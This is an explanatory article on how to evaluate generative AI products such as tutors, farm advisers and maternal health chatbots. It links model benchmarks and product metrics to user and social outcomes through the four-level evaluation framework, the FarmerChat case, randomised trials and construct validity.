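# Linking Model Metrics to Social Outcomes in Evaluating Generative AI Products

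## What it means to evaluate a generative AI product

A generative AI product is software that uses a generative model to write, speak, draw or carry out tasks at a person's request. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants, health helplines and homework tutors. Evaluating such a product means gathering evidence about how well it works. "Works" can refer to the product's output, how people use the product, or the difference it makes in their lives.

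The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits that build AI tools, encountered this ambiguity among its own partners. Its *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* reports that engineers take "evaluation" to mean quick tests of a language model, in the spirit of OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's remark that "evals are surprisingly often all you need". Development economists take it to mean a painstaking study of what happens to people, typically a randomised controlled trial. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, suggests that a technical lead might consider the job done when the model performs well, has safeguards and ships, while an economist might consider it done when a study shows progress on development outcomes. Both could truthfully say they had evaluated the same product, even though their reports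 might have no measures in common.

Government guidance is divided in a similar way. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, defines impact evaluation as a systematic assessment of whether, how far, how and why an intervention achieved its intended impacts, so it excludes testing AI systems against technical benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers that testing. NIST recommends benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

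Engineers use the word "eval" in two ways. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, separates model benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks, from product evals, which check whether a specific piece of software does its job. For the guide's example, an agent that cancels orders, product evals might check that the agent picked the right order and that it waited for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high benchmark score on graduate-level science questions is little evidence that the agent will do either of these correctly.

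In international development, "product evaluation" has yet another meaning. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), produced with the Agency Fund and the research organisation IDinsight, uses the phrase to mean testing whether people adopt a product and keep using it. The order-cancellation agent could pass every product eval in the engineers' sense and still fail this kind of evaluation if no customers used it.

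### A homework tutor, from model to outcome

An invented example helps to keep the layers apart. Suppose a nonprofit builds a maths tutor for thirteen-year-olds to use on their homework.

A nonprofit building an AI tutor for schoolchildren starts with a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that its developer trained without an explicit application in view. The nonprofit pays for access to the model. Its engineers then connect the model to the national textbook, add translation for students who speak another language at home, install a filter for anything unsuitable for children, and write instructions telling the model to offer a hint before an answer. Together, the model and these additions form the AI system, which turns a student's question into a reply. A new textbook or a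 reworded instruction can change the replies even when the foundation model stays the same.

The product is what the student encounters, including the AI system, the app's screens, the price, the evening reminder, the rule on whether teachers can read the conversations, and how the school introduces the tutor. Two schools could use the same AI system but offer different products if one sets aside twenty minutes of class time for the tutor and the other hands out a leaflet.

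Some definitions include the user interface in the AI system. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Leaving the interface out has a practical advantage, though. Engineers can score the tutor's AI system by feeding it a file of questions, without a screen or a student, which they cannot do with the product.

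A user outcome is a change in what a user knows, feels, decides or does. For example, a student using the tutor might try a problem before asking for help, see why a minus sign was wrong, or dread maths a little less. A social outcome is a change in something people value for its own sake, such as health, learning or income, and it may occur in the user or in someone else. For the tutor, it is a lasting command of mathematics. The two kinds of outcome are hard to separate in education because knowledge is both what the user gains and what society values. One workable distinction is to count solving an exercise with the tutor as a user outcome, and solving a similar problem months later without it as evidence of learning. The distinction is clearer when the user and the beneficiary are different people. When a nurse consults an AI tool, the nurse's decision is the user outcome and the patient's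 health is the social outcome.

Each layer produces its own numbers, and different people see each set. The figures in the table are invented. The division of labour from the second row down largely follows the Center for Global Development's brief on the guide.

| Layer | A number it might yield | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 88% correct on a public set of maths questions | The model's developer, and engineers choosing a model |
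| AI system | Maths teachers approve 91% of replies to 400 typical homework questions | The nonprofit's engineers |
| Product | 35% of students who sign up still use the tutor in week four | The product manager |
| User outcome | Students attempt six problems in ten before asking for help, up from four | User researchers and behavioural scientists |
| Social outcome | Students with the tutor score 2 marks more out of 100 in June than comparable students without it | Economists and the funder, perhaps a year later |

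The first two rows are model-level metrics, which are scores on a fixed set of inputs with no real user involved. By that definition, most of the order-cancellation checks are also model-level when engineers run them on stored examples, even though they test the entire AI system. The third row is a product-level metric, which describes how the deployed product behaves or how people use it. It is possible that no one sees all five rows. The engineer who sees the 91% figure may never hear about the exam, and the funder who reads about the 2 marks may not know that the nonprofit replaced the system halfway through the year.

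### Benchmarks, trials and stand-ins

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of nineteen people who develop products on language models, distinguishes four decisions behind the score. The construct is the quality the team cares about, such as the clarity of an AI tutor's explanations. A measurement is a way of observing it, such as having teachers read the replies. A metric is a measurement that produces a number, such as the share of replies that teachers approve. A criterion is the threshold that counts as good enough, perhaps 90% before release. Two colleagues who disagree about whether the tutor "passed" may be disagreeing about any of the four. The problem of construct validity is whether the number captures the construct at all.

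None of this shows what would have happened to the same students without the tutor, which is called the counterfactual. Students who now attempt six problems in ten, up from four, have also had several more months of lessons and might have improved anyway. *Why Evaluate*, a 2023 lecture from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, defines a programme's impact as the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. If Y(1) is a student's exam mark with the tutor and Y(0) is the same student's mark without it, the impact on that student is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both marks.

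A randomised controlled trial gets around the missing term by choosing at random who receives the product. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference between their average marks estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). J-PAL illustrates this with missed court dates in New York City, where about 40% of people summoned for low-level offences in 2015 failed to appear. The city moved everyone to a redesigned summons form. Among 23,000 people who had given a phone number, researchers then chose at random who would also get text reminders, and those who got them missed fewer dates. The trial supports a causal claim about the reminders but not about the form, because both groups received it.

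Software makes such lotteries easier to arrange, because the provider controls who can log in. The UK government guidance suggests randomising access to an AI system, the date on which people get access, or encouragement to use it. The evaluation also needs to state precisely what the other group has instead. It may be a human teacher, a paper worksheet or a simpler chatbot, and students without the AI tutor may well be using a general-purpose chatbot for the same homework. A trial that compares the tutor with nothing estimates a different effect from one that compares it with a free chatbot.

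Researchers sometimes call trials of this kind "human uplift studies", but the name can be misleading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, although a treatment's effect can be zero or negative. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it has, it meant the gain of one model version over another, not a change in human performance.

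An A/B test also assigns people at random, but it compares two versions of a product among that product's own users. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues imagine testing a chatty version of an AI farming coach against a concise one to see which keeps farmers coming back. An A/B test differs from a trial of impact mainly in its comparison group. An A/B test of an AI tutor could measure exam marks and still show only that version B beats version A, when both might be worse than no tutor. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes using the two designs in sequence, with an impact evaluation to establish a baseline, A/B tests as the product evolves, and a new impact evaluation once the product, its users or the world have changed enough to justify one.

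Teams make product decisions every week but see exam results only once a year, so they also rely on proxies, which are early or easily collected measures that stand in for the outcome of interest. For example, an October quiz might stand in for the June exam, or weekly use for learning. Correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a measure a good proxy. Keen students may use the tutor more and also score higher, so use and marks could rise together even if the tutor taught nothing. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (February 2026) makes the general point that data on engagement and technical performance cannot alone show whether an intervention improves learning, health or income. Statistical methods such as the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into one prediction, still depend on assumptions about how those measures relate to the outcome.

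A theory of change sets out the whole causal chain in advance. For the tutor, the chain might be that the nonprofit supplies the app and trains teachers, students receive hints, they practise more and correct their own mistakes, and by June they know more mathematics. Under the UK government guidance, evaluators should also write down the assumptions and risks at each stage. Here, the assumptions would include that students have a phone at home in the evening and are willing to read hints. The Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* reports that thirty specialists from computing, economics, psychology and other fields met in December 2025 to agree on common practice. They valued the theory of change because experts in one metric tend to lose sight of how it connects to the others.

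### From good answers to better lives

The central question is one of inference. A team knows that the system answers well and wants to conclude that people are better off. For the homework tutor, that conclusion rests on at least seven claims:

1. The score reflects good tutoring. The teachers who approved 91% of replies may have checked the mathematics without asking whether a thirteen-year-old could follow it.
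2. The system does as well in use as it did on the test, although real students send blurred photographs and half-sentences, and the model's developer may update the model in the middle of term.
3. The students it is meant for get the tutor and keep using it.
4. They use the replies as intended, working through the hint and not just fishing for the answer.
5. They can do more mathematics afterwards with the tutor closed, which is to say that their unassisted performance improves.
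6. They would not have improved as much without it.
7. Losses elsewhere do not cancel the gain, for instance among students who have no phone or in lessons that teachers drop to make room.

Each of these claims is empirical, and each can fail while the others hold. If the tutor replaces an older sister who explained fractions equally well, students still learn from it and only the sixth claim fails. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in programming, where AI-written code might run correctly but users might still misunderstand and misapply it. Testing whether the code runs would not reveal this. The paper also cites a survey finding that, up to December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the AI.

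Confidence shrinks quickly along such a chain. Someone who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 48% sure of all seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Progress at an early step also may not carry through to later ones. If the engineers let the tutor write out full solutions, teachers might approve more of its replies while students practised less. Conversely, a tutor that makes occasional mistakes could still teach a lot to students who learn to catch them.

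A randomised trial with the June exam as its outcome tests the end of the chain directly and skips most of the steps before it. If the exam shows no difference, the trial alone is not enough to tell whether students ignored the tutor, copied from it, or already had equally good help. A positive result is evidence about one version of the tutor in one set of schools. Applying it to next year's version, or to another country, requires a further argument that the result still holds there, which is the problem of evidence transfer.

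### Quality, benefit and cost

"The tutor works" can mean that its replies are good, that it causes students to learn, or that it is a sensible use of money. Expert scoring helps assess the quality of the replies. Showing that the tutor causes learning requires an estimate of what students would have learned without it. Deciding whether to buy it also requires prices and a list of alternatives.

The last stage of Abrol and colleagues' framework is to determine whether a product is a cost-effective way to improve development outcomes, which combines a causal question with one about cost. The Center for Global Development's later brief limits the question to whether the product improves those outcomes and lists collecting cost data as a separate task.

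A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Suppose the tutor adds 2 marks per student and costs £10 per student a year, including model fees, support and teachers' time. A homework club run by teaching assistants adds 5 marks and costs £15. The tutor yields 0.2 marks per pound and the club 0.33, so a school that can staff the club should prefer it, even though the tutor's replies are excellent and its effect is real. If the tutor's cost falls to £2, it yields 1 mark per pound and ranks above the club, although its replies and what students learn haven't changed. A school that can afford the club for everyone might still choose it for the larger gain.

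## Frameworks that arrange evaluation in levels

The homework tutor's approval score, its week-four usage and its exam results come from different kinds of evaluation. Since 2023, researchers and funders have proposed several ways to order these kinds. One scheme, written for organisations building AI products in low- and middle-income countries, has four levels: model, product, user and impact. Abrol and colleagues published the first version in April 2025. The Center for Global Development published the current wording in April 2026, in a brief accompanying the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (the Playbook).

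| Level | Question in April 2025 | Question in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI behave the way you want it to? | Does the AI system perform as intended? |
| 2. Product | Is the product being used as intended? | Does the overall product engage and retain users? |
| 3. User | Does using the product positively influence users' thoughts, feelings, and actions? | Does the product impact users' thoughts, feelings, and behavior towards the development outcome? |
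| 4. Impact | Is the AI product a cost-effective way to improve development outcomes? | Does the product improve development outcomes? |

"Development outcome" is the field's term for a social outcome.

The rewording at Level 2 changes which products pass. Students who open a maths tutor every evening to copy its answers are engaged and retained, but they are not using it as intended. The tutor fails at Level 2 under the 2025 wording, but under the 2026 wording the problem may not appear until Level 3. The Level 3 question no longer includes the word "positively", so it can also cover changes for the worse. The brief calls for teams to track at least one early sign of harm at that level.

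### From an accelerator to the Playbook

The four levels began as a description of what nonprofits were already doing. The Center for Global Development traces them to watching eight nonprofits build their products in AI for Global Development, an accelerator the Agency Fund runs with the Center and OpenAI. The Agency Fund, the Center and J-PAL published the proposal in April 2025 as a blog post that invited criticism. The Agency Fund then expanded it into a first "living" playbook. IDinsight joined the work with support from the Gates Foundation, according to IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice*.

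A scheme drawn from one accelerator might not suit other kinds of products, and its originators also wondered whether it would survive academic scrutiny. The thirty specialists who met in London in December 2025 marked up a draft beforehand, then spent two days debating whether the four levels were complete and sorting evaluation techniques by feasibility and importance. They also agreed that it would be useful to define "minimum viable evaluations", the least data collection and analysis that a team should do at each level, because many organisations and governments cannot afford the most advanced methods. The Playbook, published four months later, sets such a minimum for every level. Agreement among specialists makes a vocabulary easier to share, but it isn't evidence that teams who follow the levels build better products.

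### What "model" means at Level 1

The name of the first level is misleading. In its November draft, The Agency Fund (2025) still worded the Level 1 question as one about "the AI model", but the evaluation it described covered much more than the model. Its example is an AI agronomist in Senegal that answers farmers in Pulaar. The software checks the farmer's message for malicious intent, translates it into English, looks up relevant material, looks up the farmer's records, generates an answer, checks that the material supports the answer, and translates the answer into Pulaar. A Level 1 evaluation covers all seven steps. If the first translation names the wrong pest, the farmer gets bad advice however capable the foundation model is, and the error counts as a Level 1 failure.

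By April 2026 the question referred to "the AI system", but the level kept its old name. A nonprofit that reports a good "model evaluation" in the Playbook's sense is therefore reporting on its own assembled system, and needs a new Level 1 evaluation whenever it changes a part such as the translation tool. Even specialists can get this wrong. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI*, a response to the original proposal, summarised Level 1 as a test of whether "the underlying model" is accurate, reliable and unbiased.

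### FarmerChat at all four levels

Digital Green, a nonprofit, runs FarmerChat, an AI service that answers small farmers' questions about crops, livestock, fertiliser and pests by voice, text or image. Tim Ohlenburg of the Center for Global Development and Rikin Gandhi, Digital Green's chief executive, used it to illustrate the Playbook, so the figures come partly from the organisation whose product they describe. Ohlenburg and Gandhi report that FarmerChat has reached around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, with 16 million interactions. That is an average of ten interactions per farmer, but it could mean that most farmers use the service steadily, or that a few use it heavily and the rest tried it once. The totals show that the service reaches many people, but they don't measure whether anyone farms better.

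At Level 1, Digital Green fine-tuned the system, which means training it further on selected examples. Average recall, the share of the correct material that a system produces, rose from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop-advice benchmark. FarmerChat now produces about twice as much of the benchmark's correct material as before, but may still miss almost half. Recall also does not account for incorrect material that a system adds. A reply that gives every correct step for treating potato blight but adds a dangerous dose of pesticide has perfect recall. To catch the bad dose, evaluators would need a measure such as precision, the share of what the system produced that is correct. Ohlenburg and Gandhi acknowledge that recall improved much more for some crops than for others, so the average may mean little to a farmer who grows a crop with less improvement. Recall also does not directly measure faithfulness,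 relevance or accessibility, the three qualities that Digital Green looks for according to The Agency Fund.

The Level 2 figures come from changes to the product. When Digital Green removed lengthy registration requirements, sign-up completion rose 21 percent. As a relative increase, that could mean a rise from 50 to about 60 farmers in every hundred, or from 10 to 12. This is decent evidence that the old form discouraged people from signing up, especially since Digital Green had learned to test one change at a time. The evidence for lasting use is weaker, because the people a long form deters may also be the ones who stop using the product within a week.

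Queries to FarmerChat rose 31 percent in a partnership with a phone company that waived data charges for the app. Ohlenburg and Gandhi describe this only as an association. The company may have advertised the offer, or existing users may have asked more questions without any new farmers joining. Still, it is plausible that price affected use. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of Kenyan users, some farmers complained that they could not use the app without buying data. Ohlenburg and Gandhi also report another Level 2 measure, longer sessions among farmers who engaged with the app's visual stories, but warn that the extra time could be a sign of confusion.

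Their main Level 3 figure comes from a Kenyan survey in which around seven in ten users reported taking practical action on the app's advice. This matches the 60 Decibels study, in which interviewers phoned 450 randomly chosen people who had used FarmerChat at least once since January 2025. Seventy percent said they had applied some of its advice in the previous 30 days.

The same survey included a stricter test. Interviewers, who did not know how the app had replied, reminded farmers of questions they had recently asked it and asked what they had done as a result. Analysts compared the reported action with the stored reply. Of the 450 farmers, 96% remembered at least one question, 66% reported an action or decision, and 49% reported one that matched the reply at least in part. About a quarter of the sample reported an action that matched completely. A farmer who bought a recommended supplement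 for chickens but skipped the recommended greens counted as a partial match.

The share who acted on advice thus falls from seven in ten to one in two, or one in four, as the definition of acting on advice tightens. These figures are self-reports from people who had chosen to use the service, and the interviewers did not see their fields. Some farmers may have done what they already planned to do. The analysts compared farmers' actions with the app's recommendations rather than with good agronomy, so others may have followed poor advice. The survey also had no comparison group, so the 78% who credited the app with a "much better" season were giving their opinion of how the season would have gone without it. Because half of the respondents had been to university or polytechnic, the results may not carry over to farmers with little schooling.

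Women make up 35% of FarmerChat's users. In the Kenyan survey, they gave the service a net promoter score of 75, compared with 57 among men. (The score is the percentage of people very likely to recommend a product minus the percentage unlikely to.) The women's score is subject to survivorship bias because those who answered had already joined. Digital Green has difficulty recruiting other women, and it attributes their caution to low trust in a male-dominated sector. Researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) are also watching farmers use the app in India and Kenya. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports their preliminary observation that trust rises when the advice agrees with farmers' own experience, which could help explain which farmers keep using the app.

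For Level 4, Digital Green is running randomised trials with IFPRI and the University of Bordeaux. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers one covering 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with 3,000 planned observations. A computer assigned 150 villages to FarmerChat, 150 to a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, 150 to both and 150 to neither. Randomising whole villages is sensible because farmers share FarmerChat's advice, and if neighbours were in different groups, the comparison farmers would soon hear it too. In the 60 Decibels survey, 79% of users had passed on advice in the previous month. The trial runs until March 2027, and no results had appeared by early December 2026.

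Until they do, the case that FarmerChat raises farm incomes has to rely on evidence from similar services. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, randomised the rollout of another digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India and found significant gains in knowledge and in the adoption of recommended practices. This makes an effect on Kenyan farmers' practices plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect of a different service would be or whether it would raise their incomes.

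### An earlier framework, built for safety

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a similar framework, with three layers, about eighteen months before the four-level proposal. Capability evaluation covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. Human interaction evaluation covers people's experience of using the system, such as whether it works for them in a real setting and whether they rely on it too much. Systemic impact evaluation covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

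They use misinformation as a worked example. Engineers can measure how often a system makes false statements. Finding out whether those statements deceive anyone requires research with people, because it depends on who reads them and how clearly the application labels them. Whether false statements erode public knowledge also depends on institutions, such as reliable fact-checkers, which tests of the system or of individual readers would not capture.

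The reasoning comes from safety engineering, where engineers once assessed hazardous plants by examining how each component might fail and adding up the results. Weidinger and colleagues argue that this method is inadequate when software and people interact freely, because danger can arise from the combination even when every part works. In their review of the evaluations they could find up to October 2023, most of those for social and ethical harms were at the capability layer.

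The Playbook and the DeepMind framework differ first in purpose. A team using the Playbook's four levels is mostly trying to find out whether a product does good, though it also checks for harm along the way. Weidinger and colleagues set out to find harm, which changes how one interprets the same number. For example, daily use of a companion chatbot would be encouraging at Level 2, but a safety researcher would treat it as a measure of exposure and a reason to check for dependence or isolation.

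Product use probably has its own level in the Playbook but not in the DeepMind framework because the two have different purposes. A nonprofit can fail just because nobody opens its app. Weidinger and colleagues place usability in the human interaction layer and the adoption of AI across countries in the systemic layer, and they set no threshold for retention. Their technical layer is also narrower in that it has no explicit place for the Senegalese agronomist's translation and retrieval steps, because they define an AI system as a foundation model, perhaps with fine-tuning and filters, that is ready to go into a product.

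The largest gap concerns effects on society as a whole. A Level 4 evaluation typically compares people who have a product with people who do not, so it cannot detect effects that are the same for both groups. Suppose FarmerChat persuaded a million farmers to plant the same potato, and the price of potatoes fell everywhere. Farmers in the comparison villages would lose money too, so the trial could show a gain even if the app had left potato growers as a whole poorer. The Playbook treats spillovers between groups mainly as contamination for evaluators to limit through careful design, whereas Weidinger and colleagues would study the fall in price itself.

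### Stages, scopes or links in a chain

In this literature, "level" has at least three meanings, and each suggests a different next step for a team.

Some readers treat the levels as stages in time. IDinsight described them as showing what to test at each stage of a product's maturity, and The Agency Fund has called them iterative but also said they have a "natural progression". FarmerChat doesn't fit this reading well, because Digital Green was still improving recall at Level 1 while it ran trials at Level 4. It was right to do both, since users keep asking new questions and developers keep updating models. Weidinger and colleagues reject a time order for their own layers and say evaluators can work on all of them at once.

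Abrol and colleagues originally described the levels as having "broadening scope", which is true of some steps but not all. A claim about a reply concerns one piece of software, whereas a claim about income also depends on rain, credit and prices. Levels 2 and 3, however, concern the same users and differ in what the evaluator wants to know about them. The evidence can even narrow, as it does from the logs of 1.6 million FarmerChat users to a trial with 3,000 planned observations.

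In a third reading, the levels are links in a causal chain, which is the role that the specialists in London gave to the theory of change. The Agency Fund's draft presents the chain as a "user funnel" with six stages: a person enters the programme, completes the setup, starts using the product, keeps using it, changes in some near-term way, and gains the long-term outcome. The first four stages belong to Level 2, the fifth to Level 3 and the sixth to Level 4. Level 1 has no stage of its own. Good replies make users more likely to move from one stage to the next, alongside other conditions such as price and trust.

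The causal reading is the most useful one for interpreting evidence, provided that a good score at one level is not taken as proof that it leads to the next. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose maize has fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar. She describes the problem to an AI app in Kikuyu and sends a photograph. The app identifies the pest correctly but recommends a chemical spray that she cannot afford. Because the diagnosis is right and she may well return with more questions, the app could do well at Levels 1 and 2 without improving her harvest. Some real farmers report a similar obstacle. Of the 137 farmers in the 60 Decibels survey who had not applied FarmerChat's advice, 19% gave financial constraints as a reason.

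If the app instead suggests a remedy she can afford, such as crushing the egg masses by hand, she might save her maize and then delete the app to free up space on her phone. She would count as a loss in the retention figures, although she is exactly the person the app was meant to help. PxD's *Customized Advisory Services in India* (2025), a report on digital advice for farmers, draws on a randomised evaluation to conclude that engagement did not necessarily indicate the size of the benefit, and that less engaged farmers could gain more. Someone has to receive the advice for it to do any good, even if only from a neighbour, but a product can succeed without a high retention rate.

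The levels also combine what evaluators measure with how they establish the cause. In the Nakuru trial, the primary outcomes are farmers' access to and use of advice, their knowledge and adoption of good practices, and their ability to make decisions. Income is a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes belong mostly to Levels 2 and 3, but the trial's method, a randomised comparison with villages that lack the app, is typical of Level 4. Someone who hears that a product "has Level 4 evidence" therefore can't tell from the label which outcomes improved. The reverse also happens, when people report higher incomes, a Level 4 outcome, in a survey with no comparison group.

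### Whether to take the levels in order

Abrol and colleagues recommend evaluating performance and safety first, then engagement, then effects on users, before running a full impact evaluation. They urge funders to look at Level 1 results before demanding a trial, arguing that an unreliable AI is unlikely to improve anyone's life and a product people ignore will probably have no effect.

The argument from cost is strong. Suppose a funder is considering ten products, and each product costs £20,000 to test and £300,000 to trial. Trials of all ten would cost £3 million. If preliminary tests eliminate six, the total falls to £1.4 million, with £200,000 for the tests and £1.2 million for four trials. A trial that starts too early can also mislead, because a poor result may reflect a faulty prototype that the team would have replaced within a month. But the full saving is worth having only if the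 six rejected products would have failed anyway. If the funder rejected one for weak retention when it was helping people, as the armyworm app helped the farmer who deleted it, nobody will discover the mistake.

Safety is a second reason to evaluate the levels in order, and a decisive one for some dangers. Suppose one FarmerChat user in 10,000 received advice that led to pesticide poisoning. Among 1.6 million users, that would be 160 people. In a trial with 1,500 farmers in the treatment group, the expected number would be 0.15, so the trial would most likely record no cases. Experts who try to make the system fail by asking it difficult questions before launch are far more likely to find the fault.

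When harms build up slowly, a strict sequence can delay the evidence of them. An AI tutor that gives away answers may pass its tests and keep students coming back while they learn less than they would have without it. Engagement data has to come from real users, so many people may already have been harmed by the time a team is satisfied with its Level 2 results. The specialists in London leaned towards permitting experiments and tightening safeguards once harms had come to light, because they feared that pure precaution would stifle innovation. That position is reasonable for harms that users notice and report. But the harm to the tutor's students may not come to light until somebody compares them with students who had no tutor, and the sequence leaves that comparison until last.

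The Playbook reduces the problem by including a safety measure at Level 1 and a warning sign of harm at Level 3. IDinsight's proposed cycle goes further by putting the first impact evaluation straight after basic checks of the model and product. A team can also avoid some of the delay by randomising the launch, as Cole and colleagues did in India. Few organisations can reach every village or school in the first month, so some people will have to wait anyway. If the team chooses who waits by lottery, it can start comparing outcomes as soon as the first users arrive, while its engineers are still working on Level 1.

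## What a benchmark or model score measures

Suppose a nonprofit runs a health adviser that answers pregnant women's questions by text message, and reports that 80% of its replies are helpful. That is a Level 1 result in the Playbook's terms. The meaning of the 80% figure depends on decisions the team made before anyone graded a reply.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate those decisions with a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. They argue that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring democracy or media bias, because nobody can observe the concept directly and people disagree about what it means. Applied to "helpful", the framework has four steps:

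1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a helpful reply. A midwife may be thinking of medical accuracy, and an anxious mother of reassurance.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition tied to things an observer can check. The team might count a reply as helpful only if it names an action, says how soon to take it, and agrees with the national guideline.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure for checking. Here it could be two midwives with written instructions, a rule for settling their disagreements, and a formula for adding up the results.
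4. The measurements are the individual results. Reply 17 passes, reply 18 fails, and 40 of 50 pass overall.

Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant writes that she has a bad headache and swollen hands. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The adviser kindly replies that headaches are common in late pregnancy and suggests water and rest. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean friendly and on topic would pass this reply, but it fails under the team's definition because she needs a blood pressure check that day.

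According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. One of their examples is StereoSet, a stereotyping benchmark whose description defines a stereotype only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped build it had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Mathematics benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. MATH starts from problem-solving ability and FrontierMath from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research, yet people cite both as evidence of "mathematical reasoning".

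Guidance for nonprofits can also leave the goal undefined. The Agency Fund (2025) illustrates scoring with an example that goes from "helpful" to "answer relevance" to an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies) to "4 out of 5", but no step defines "helpful". The headache reply is relevant to the question and could easily earn a 4. The Agency Fund asks the product owner to confirm that each metric is an acceptable stand-in for the goal, but that is hard to do before anyone has defined the goal precisely.

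### Steps of measurement and levels of evaluation

Wallach and colleagues call their four steps "levels", but these are different from the Playbook's levels. A team needs all four steps at every Playbook level, as these invented entries for the health adviser show.

| Evaluation level | Background concept | Systematized concept | Instrument | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Helpful replies | Gives the guideline's action and a deadline | Two midwives with instructions | 40 of 50 replies |
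| Product | Engaged users | Sends a question in each of four consecutive weeks | A count from the message log | 35% of users |
| User | Timely care-seeking | Visits a clinic within a day of a warning sign | A phone survey checked against clinic registers | 52 of 90 women |
| Impact | Safer pregnancies | Fewer severe complications than without the adviser | Hospital records from a randomised trial | 11 per 1,000 women, against 14 |

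Moving from left to right makes a claim more precise, but only moving down the table brings it closer to anyone's health.

A precise score can still lack construct validity. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for it, several of which would be useful here. Content validity would be in doubt if midwives pointed out that a good adviser sometimes has to ask a question before recommending anything. Discriminant validity would be in doubt if the helpfulness score rose and fell with the length of the reply. To check predictive validity, the team could see whether women who received passing replies were more likely to reach a clinic in time. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the measure. If engineers try to raise the score by having the model tell every woman to go to the clinic that day, the replies may pass while seriously ill women wait longer to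 be seen.

There is no fixed point at which a measure becomes valid enough. Wallach and colleagues ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, and for a new validity check whenever someone uses the measure in a new context.

### How a team builds its own test

The Playbook recommends six steps for Level 1, according to the Center for Global Development. The team chooses a rubric (the qualities replies should have) and then metrics for those qualities. It builds a golden dataset, scores the system's replies and analyses the errors, automates the scoring, and finally attacks the system to find weaknesses. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service by text message, chose medical accuracy, personability and simplicity for its rubric. The Agency Fund suggests stopping at about five qualities, partly because they conflict; a complete answer about headaches, for example, is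 rarely short.

The practitioners' guide from hamel.dev recommends doing error analysis before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers who are ticking items may overlook problems that nobody anticipated. A domain expert reads at least 30 conversations, writes free notes on whatever went wrong, and sorts the notes into kinds of failure. The expert keeps reading, usually through 100 or more conversations, until no new kinds of failure appear. Reviewers' standards also shift as they read, so a rubric written on the first day may no longer reflect those standards by the end.

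This advice works for most qualities but is a poor way to discover rare dangers. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30 (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The health team should write down its safety requirements before reading any conversations, then base the rest of the rubric on the errors it finds.

A golden dataset can come from old conversations between women and nurses, from questions that experts write and answer, or from a relevant subset of a public dataset. The questions should include misspellings, mixed languages, requests outside the adviser's scope and deliberate abuse. The Agency Fund warns against having a language model draft the ideal answers for experts to check, arguing that correcting an answer is harder than writing one. The hamel.dev guide describes invented questions as unreliable for medicine and for languages with little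 online text, both of which are common for this sort of adviser.

Replies can be scored by statistical methods, a language model or experts. Statistical scorers such as BLEU and ROUGE compare the wording of a reply with that of the approved answer. They are fast and almost free, but they can give a high score to a reply that contradicts the approved answer, since "take aspirin" and "do not take aspirin" share most of their words. An LLM judge can detect the difference, but it costs more and also makes mistakes. Scoring by experts, in this case midwives, is the slowest and most expensive option, so The Agency Fund would use it mainly to calibrate the automated scorers and for final checks.

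Calibration matters because an LLM judge's errors distort changes in the score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the replies that midwives would pass and 30% of those they would fail. If 80% of replies are good, the judge passes 78% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is close to the true figure. But if the true figure rises to 90%, the judge passes only 84%, so a gain of ten points appears as six. To detect such errors, hamel.dev recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples by hand for each kind of failure and keeping 40 to 45% of them untouched for a final test of the judge. It also recommends pass or fail over marks out of five, because annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and default to middle scores.

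In red-teaming, the adversarial step, testers play malicious, confused or unusual users. For the health adviser, a tester might describe a warning sign in the tenth message of a chat about baby names. Red-teaming can show that a dangerous failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it, because testers deliberately search for failures.

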